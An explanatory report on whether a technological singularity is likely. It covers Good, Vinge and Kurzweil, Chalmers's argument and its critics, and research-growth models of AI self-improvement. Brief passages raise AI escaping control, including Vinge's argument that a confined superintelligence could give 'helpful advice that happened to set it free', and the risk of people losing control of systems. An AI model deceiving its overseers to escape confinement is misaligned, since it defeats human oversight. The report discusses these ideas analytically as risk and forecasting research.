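# The likelihood of a technological singularity, and what its component technologies would change without one

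## What a technological singularity is, and the three technologies said to lead to it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so fast, or so deeply, that earlier ways of predicting it fail. People who expect one usually argue that human thought produces technology, so if technology produced better thinkers, they could produce better technology, including still better thinkers, and each round might take less time than the last. Three technologies could in principle start this cycle: artificial intelligence (AI), biological enhancement of human intelligence, and whole-brain emulation, which means running a computer model of a particular brain.

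The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0, where it has no defined value, and physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics stop working. The word is a metaphor when applied to history. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose books did much to popularize the idea, uses it because he thinks people at their present level of intelligence cannot comprehend so radical a shift. He says in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that he does not expect rates of change to become infinite.

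### Origins of the idea

The idea of a singularity predates the term. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long and eventually take control. The word "singularity" first appears in connection with technological progress in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on as people knew it. His paraphrase is a single sentence in a long memoir and does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science.

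The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He guessed that it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

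Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, joined Good's argument to von Neumann's word. Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and he had already used the term in a magazine piece ten years earlier. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users;
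- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Progress on every route except the biological one depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

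Vinge also included a condition that shorter quotations of Good often omit, that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge doubted that it would be. He argued that a confined mind whose keepers thought a million times more slowly would eventually come up with helpful advice that happened to set it free. He also suspected that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that technical progress without it would bring a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed.

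The date most often given for the singularity is 2045, which Kurzweil proposed in a 2005 book. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs his arithmetic. He projected that by the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world would by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, so each year's new hardware would perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. That equals his estimate of the capacity of all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy that much, and a single year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil judged this change profound enough to call it the singularity.

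AI Impacts saw no reason to set the decisive point at a billion times human capacity when Kurzweil expected machines to match human capacity in the early 2030s. The calculation also does not establish that the software would be ready in time. For that, Kurzweil relied on exponential growth in understanding of the brain, which other commentators disputed. In 2024 he kept the date and reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. The hardware trend had held up well, but the 2045 date still depends on that trend and on a threshold he chose. Good's argument was entirely about machines improving themselves, which the calculation does not model.

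### Three meanings of the word

Kurzweil, Vinge and Good made different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, distinguished them in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), describing a modest core version and a strong version of each.

*Accelerating change* is the view that advances in technology speed up later advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime. In its strong form, the view is that progress follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil is the chief advocate.

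Vinge describes the singularity as an *event horizon*, or limit to prediction. He argues that human brains have produced every social and technical advance so far, so a future produced by smarter minds will differ in kind. In the strong form of this idea, such a future is entirely unpredictable, because only someone as smart as the smarter mind could foresee what it would do. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who played at its level.

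The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from Good. Intelligence makes technology, so a technology that raises intelligence helps produce further technology that raises it again. In the strong form of the idea, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom in a nuclear chain reaction sets off more than one other. The process reaches superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, before physical limits stop it.

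Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends today's hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the world after that point is predictable, which contradicts Vinge. The forecaster also assumes that progress keeps its old pace once machines do the research, which contradicts Good. Evidence for one meaning of "singularity" may therefore not support another, and may even count against it.

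*Models of singularity* (2011) makes finer distinctions, listing self-improving technology of any kind and the mere emergence of superintelligence as separate meanings of "singularity". In his reply to commentators, *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms for a rapid rise to superintelligence, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. From here on, "singularity" means a transition brought about by an intelligence explosion, unless the text says otherwise.

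In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the singularity was under way, but described it as part of one continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point. His claim may well be true of accelerating change, but that would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun.

### The three technologies

**Artificial intelligence** means computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence. Developers train today's leading systems, which are large neural networks, on text, code and other data rather than programming their abilities line by line. Increasingly, they also let the systems attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI is the most discussed candidate for an explosion because AI research is mostly work on computers, so AI can take part in it, and because an improved system can join the research almost as soon as it exists. Davidson,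 Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, put the time needed to train a new leading model at about three months. That is roughly the generation time, the time from one improved mind to the next one it helps to make. AI might also lead to better AI by designing better chips or running the factories that make them, but the delays there range from many months to years.

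**Biological enhancement** means raising human intelligence by genetic selection, gene editing, drugs or devices joined to the brain. It covers two of Vinge's four routes. In this version of the loop, enhanced scientists would devise the next, better enhancement. The loop would be slow with genetic methods, because a child whose parents chose among embryos needs two decades or more to become a scientist. A drug or an implant could shorten the wait by working on adults. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than building AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He counted ordinary tools as first steps, such as the Internet and the pairing of a trained scientist with a good workstation.

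**Whole-brain emulation**, which is not one of Vinge's four routes, would require a map of a brain's neurons and their connections (a connectome), enough knowledge of how each part behaves, and a computer able to run the resulting model. It is attractive because engineers might copy a mind without first understanding how its intelligence arises. Because an emulation would be software, its operators could also duplicate it and run it faster as computers improved.

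The computing power of the human brain has long been disputed. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which a minority placed the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, which could have left those computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge also doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He called a human-equivalent mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand subjective years would arrive at any human insight. An intelligence explosion that began with emulations would probably require some of them to find ways to make better minds or build AI, beyond running faster copies of the same minds.

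### From useful tools to an explosion

Discussions of AI often slide between claims of very different strength. Four need separating:

1. AI helps with AI research.
2. AI automates AI research.
3. Progress then accelerates without added inputs, such as more people or more computing power.
4. The acceleration is large enough to transform the world.

AI clearly helps with AI research already. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But writing code is only part of research. Full automation requires systems that make technical advances at least as well as human researchers, at the same cost. Even then, companies might keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption.

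Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from a machine that can design machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), quotes his sentence as an example of treating full automation as if it were enough. It may not be enough, because improvements can become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a shortage of computing power or data can hold up a laboratory however capable its researchers are. The paper calls an acceleration self-sustaining when a technology's growth rate rises with its level while all outside inputs stay fixed. Recent rapid AI progress does not meet that test by itself, since the industry has kept adding people and chips.

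Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated in September 2026 that the loop was then too weak for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and found that each added point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since the arrival of coding agents, each point had raised it by about 9%. That figure had been rising, and they do not rule out that it will reach 15% in the near future.

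An acceleration could sustain itself and still leave most of life much as it was. AI might improve very fast at making AI more efficient, a narrow skill with quick and clear tests of success, without improving nearly as fast at medicine or construction. The acceleration might also be brief, ending when some input runs short. Chan and colleagues, who think an explosion is possible and urge governments to prepare for one, acknowledge that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation remained slow.

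The steps also don't have to follow a strict sequence. Davidson and colleagues point out that replacing human researchers with AI could make progress much faster in a single jump, with no acceleration afterwards. They would still call a large enough jump an intelligence explosion.

Part of the disagreement is over what that term means. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold and call any exact speed "fairly arbitrary". If AI progress ran ten times faster than today for two years and then levelled off, each of those years would bring a decade's advances. That would be an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under Cunningham and colleagues'. An equation could also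 meet the latter definition by reaching infinity in the year 2300, without implying anything unusual for this century.

From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues do, but extends the term to all three technologies. It means a large acceleration of progress in intelligence, caused by intelligence improving itself, that fits years of earlier progress into months or less. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called singular growth, and it occurs in certain mathematical models. Such models can be sensitive to small differences. Sandberg (2009) found in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even slightly increasing returns, where each gain makes the next one somewhat easier, generally lead to radical growth.

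### Two questions

Most of the attention goes to whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and less to how much difference it would make, though opinions on that differ at least as widely. Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion would bring forward, by years or decades, benefits such as medical cures that AI would eventually help to deliver at its present pace. On that view, much of the difference is in timing, but the timing could have serious consequences. Societies would have less time to adapt, people could lose control of the systems, and whoever held the most capable ones might escape the usual checks on power.

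If the singularity never came, Vinge expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complexity of designing it. Machines would be very powerful but would never begin to think, and people would probably look back on the period as both a golden age and the end of progress. By 2026, however, capable thinking machines existed without a singularity and were already writing most of the code at the companies that build them. How these machines and the two biological routes would change society without an intelligence explosion is therefore a separate question.

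## The argument that smarter minds will build still smarter ones

Good went in one step from a machine that can design machines to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers broke that step into premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

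1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, which is slower than most believers in an explosion expect. A superintelligence that emerged gradually over fifty years would satisfy the conclusion without any explosion. Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain to get a faster transition.

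Every line of the argument also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban or lack of interest. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the conclusion would be almost trivial if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater.

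### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation. He argues that if the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation will be an AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The philosopher John Searle has argued that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, since a system that merely behaved superintelligently would still transform the world. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI, though few people would say that of the systems of 2026.

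The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation may have the same weakness, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, since developers can improve the algorithm or continue the training. A critic of this premise would have to hold that human intelligence lies close to a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what humans can build. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped so close to such a limit.

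### The proportionality thesis

The third premise uses Good's idea. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds another 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the series will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. The series continues only if a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

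The thesis does not have to hold for ever. Chalmers uses a hundredfold increase as an example of what superintelligence might require, and at 10% a generation that takes 49 generations. If each gain is only half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the series stalls almost at once. Starting from 100 units of intelligence:

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
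| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

If the first generation of machines improves on the starting point by 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total improvement never exceeds about 21.4%. If the gains instead shrink more slowly, as 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), there is no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

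The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that intelligence would reach a limit if each increase were smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules this out. His reply is correct, but it leaves open whether machines could keep producing such generations, and Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument that they could.

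His positive evidence is thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average person, and suggests that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements, so it cannot show that the thesis would hold through a long series of machines. Thorstad also objects that the example concerns design skill rather than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

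A teacher in a Berkeley audience remarked that what applies to designing machines may also apply to teaching people, and Chalmers developed the idea into an analogy to Good's argument, or perhaps a parody of it. In this version, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The obvious reply is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that human brains limit how far the process could go. Machine design may avoid both problems, but Good's reasoning alone does not show that it does.

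Chalmers argues that even if machines soon stopped becoming more intelligent, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a system that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It works for any ability if having more of it makes one proportionally better at building systems that have it, and programming is a plausible example. But programming ability might explode while the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific problems or making peace, improved very little. He expects enough correlation between abilities to make an explosion interesting, but calls its extent an open question.

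AI researchers often overlook these conditions. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research, though academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

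### Bostrom's version: effort and difficulty

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two things that the proportionality thesis runs together:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit from its present level. A more intelligent machine can contribute more effort, but the next improvement may also be harder. If doubling a machine's intelligence doubled both the effort and the difficulty, they would cancel out and intelligence would rise by the same amount every year. If only the effort doubled, intelligence would grow exponentially, though perhaps slowly.

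To model an intelligence explosion, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls as intelligence rises. Thorstad reports that in this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom thought that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, and was unlikely to take decades.

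Several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are plausible on their own. Engineers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation, a system could absorb a library of new data, and operators could give it more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such things may happen but sees no reason to think they would be enough to produce superintelligence. One critic in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion of the chapter, argued that a stock of unused hardware or data can give only a one-time boost. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever software insight might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

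Bostrom also uses the history of computing to argue for falling recalcitrance. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while effort stays roughly constant, each unit of improvement must be getting easier. But Thorstad points out that chipmakers kept hardware improving only by greatly increasing their spending on research, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

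Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that machine intelligence would keep growing exponentially or faster until it exceeded ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice. He thinks this is improbable from the outset and needs correspondingly strong evidence, because periods of rapid growth usually end. For example, a famous 1960 model implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it was then.

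He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and later ones take days or weeks. Machines may fish better than people, but they would be fishing in the same pond. Bottlenecks are a separate obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous but the remaining tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The factories that make these chips also cost billions of dollars.

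Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

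But this objection depends on the scale used. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that the Elo ratings used for chess and Go are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so a steady rise in a program's rating means an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers's argument has the same weakness, since an explosion on one scale may disappear on a logarithmic one. He asks for a scale that fits our intuitive judgements of intelligence, but researchers have not agreed on one.

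Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth by many orders of magnitude. He concedes that even if ideas become harder to find, this may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. An intelligence explosion, as defined here, could be far smaller than the one he disputes. In his bottleneck example, progress can speed up at most tenfold, which would still allow a decade of progress in a year.

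### Chollet on surroundings and culture

Thorstad was willing to grant that general intelligence exists. François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, disputed this in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that there is only skill at particular problems in a particular setting. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

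Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives worlds without any pattern the same weight as worlds like ours. In his example, a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession starts at even odds and adjusts to the flips so far. After a couple of hundred flips it does about as well on that coin, and it can also learn a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. It is therefore more general, even though it would gain nothing in a world of pure chance. Yudkowsky thinks people are more general than octopuses in the same sense, and can work even on the Moon.

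Chollet's point about culture is harder to answer. He observes that children raised in the wild do not acquire language or other human abilities, and that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. He concludes that human intelligence lies mostly in civilization, with its books, tools and accumulated science, so a better brain on its own would achieve little. Yudkowsky replies that differences in intelligence between people are a poor guide to the effects of larger differences, since all human brains have nearly the same design. He points out that even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, which does not show that humans can't. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself.

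AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human culture, but Go is unusually easy to practise because a program can play as many games as its computers allow and the rules always determine who won. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that AI performance will level off in work where nobody can verify the answers. However, today's leading systems learn from an enormous stock of human writing, so they are not cut off from culture as a child raised in the wild would be.

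Chollet accepted on the AI Podcast that self-improvement is real and can accelerate problem-solving. He expects no explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In his essay, he gave science as an example, claiming that its progress has been linear. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but blames human bureaucracy and the need to teach each new scientist from scratch, whereas software can be copied. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for their computers. The two disagree about how much bottlenecks would slow self-improvement, which neither had measured.

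### Hanson on many small contributions

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one machine or project could race ahead of everyone else. In a debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, he argued that progress comes from many small contributions spread across an economy. If so, a machine that improved its own design would add one contribution among many and would still depend on the rest.

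Yudkowsky thinks the key issue is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed. If the return is high enough, a single system might outpace many minds working together. In his reply to Chollet, he cites a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds combine inefficiently, probably because speech is so slow. But chess requires no laboratories or suppliers, so the game is weak evidence about an economy.

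Hanson's view is a better argument against one system suddenly becoming dominant than against an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's premises would be just as true if many AI systems, spread across many companies, designed their successors together.

Hanson objected that the conclusion of Chalmers's argument is too weak to matter. He reasoned that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so intelligence would eventually reach any level even without AI. Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to 90 points in three centuries, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but is far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

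### What only measurement can settle

If each generation builds another that is better by a fixed ratio, it follows logically that the series will reach any finite level. What counts as superintelligence, and on which scale, is a matter of definition. But only evidence can establish whether more intelligent systems are proportionally better designers, how the difficulty of improving them changes, or whether programming ability brings other abilities with it.

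Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years that the returns to brain size were increasing. That is some reason to doubt that intelligence had reached diminishing returns. But natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, and none of those ancestors was designing brains, so this is only indirect evidence about whether smarter minds would build still smarter ones.

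Measurements of AI would be more direct, but they also have limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth, returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity, because weak growth at one level may be followed by much stronger growth at another. This counts equally against sceptics who extrapolate from past diminishing returns and against Chalmers's use of Turing. An explosion that only has to fit years of progress into months involves a much smaller range, so evidence from the next few generations of AI systems could do much to show whether one is likely.

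Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines, would decide not to build the next generation. He and a group of cadets and staff at the West Point military academy discussed whether the US government might try to prevent advanced AI because of the danger of an intelligence explosion. They agreed that it would not, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power would develop it first.

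## When a feedback loop produces explosive growth

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all described progress that depends on the capability already reached. A differential equation, which gives the speed of a change at each moment, makes the idea exact:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability on some numerical scale, dA/dt is its gain per year, and the constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, r, determines how the gain changes as capability rises. When r is 1, doubling capability doubles the yearly gain, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. When r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the gain, and the yearly percentage growth falls. When r is above 1, the yearly percentage growth keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which makes the growth singular.

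Suppose capability starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the three curves are still so close that a rough measurement might not distinguish them. They separate as their doubling times diverge. With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes just under eight months and each later one takes about 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly five years. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so capability never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate has halved by the fifth year.

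In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Moravec solved the equation for exponents slightly above 1. With the same starting values, growth reaches infinity after one year if the exponent r is 2, after five years if it is 1.2, and after a hundred years if it is 1.01. It takes longer as r approaches 1, but any r above 1 still leads to infinity in a finite time. Doubling k would halve these times without changing which exponents lead to infinity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction with a "reproduction number" for improvements, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. In its simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress but does not make the loop self-amplifying.

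### Jones's model of research

The exponent in any real field depends on how research works. Recent models of AI progress mostly start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of a technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, because some researchers repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

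With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so technology cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology has sustained exponential growth in practice because better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms, and found research productivity falling sharply everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of transistors on computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

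The 18-fold rise in research effort is weaker evidence against an explosion than it may seem, because chip density rose far more. If density doubled every two years for forty years, it rose about a millionfold. In Jones's model, those figures make β only about a fifth of λ. The calculation is rough, and it assumes that the researchers Bloom and colleagues counted produced all the progress. But it shows that research can get much harder while each extra researcher still brings a large return.

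### When AI supplies the researchers

Jones's model behaves differently once the technology does its own research. Toby Ord of Oxford University explains the step in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing an AI system needs to reach a given level of ability. If AI does all the research, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and with compute held fixed the equation becomes:

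dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is therefore r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential when λ exceeds β. If β is 0.2 and λ is 0.4, r is 0.8 when a fixed human staff does the work, the value in the slowest column of the table. When AI does the work, r is 1.2, the value in the column that reaches infinity, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general rule that does not require constant exponents. They measure each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and the total is the sum of the loops' strengths. Growth keeps accelerating on its own while the total is above 1. If, in the example above, a 1% gain in efficiency added only 0.5% to the effective research workforce, the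 loop through AI labour would contribute 0.2 instead of 0.4, the total would be exactly 1, and growth would be only exponential. The elasticities may also fall as some input runs short.

Other loops can add to the total. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include one in which higher economic output pays for more research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when several organizations share their improvements, the whole field can be self-amplifying even if no single organization is. That fits Hanson's picture of many small contributions.

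The meaning of r differs between these papers. Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research, the long-run percentage gain in a technology from each one percent increase in research effort, which is the ratio λ/β in Jones's model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) also use it this way in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. This ratio and the growth exponent, the other version of r, always pass 1 together, but they can differ widely. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, the ratio is 2 and the growth exponent is 1.2. Anyone who mistakenly put the ratio into the growth equation would expect infinity after one year instead of five. With the illustrative values that Li and colleagues take from Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, both versions of r are about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which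 Jones's model does not allow.

These models assume that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements one after another. He therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise this limit.

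If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, though more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. But he says that researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling moves, so they can't use past values of λ and β to predict when an explosion would happen.

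### Computers that speed up their own improvement

Some computer scientists modelled the loop before economists did. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that the price of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that artificial computer scientists would eventually join the human ones.

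Ord retells the idea with simpler numbers. Suppose the speed of computers doubles in two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers do all the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum has infinitely many terms but never exceeds four, so the model gives infinite computing speed at the end of the fourth year.

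In Solomonoff's equations, the time to reach infinity depends on how much people spend on artificial computer scientists. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much capacity as the whole human community of computer scientists, growth reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing gets much cheaper in the meantime.

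In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tested how much such results depend on optimistic assumptions. He first supposed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If people produce knowledge at a steady pace, computers improve exponentially, as they had for decades, but if the computers produce the knowledge, their speed goes to infinity.

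Moravec thought the first assumption was surely too generous, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He weakened it so that total computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, which would happen if both the number of computers and the power of each one grew in proportion to knowledge. The equations still reached infinity in finite time. When total computing power was proportional to knowledge, growth was only exponential. He had expected no singularity between those two cases, but found that it appears somewhere in that range.

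Neither man included the growing cost of chip research that Bloom and colleagues later measured, or the time it takes to build a factory for each new generation of chips. The construction time matters more for whether growth is singular.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

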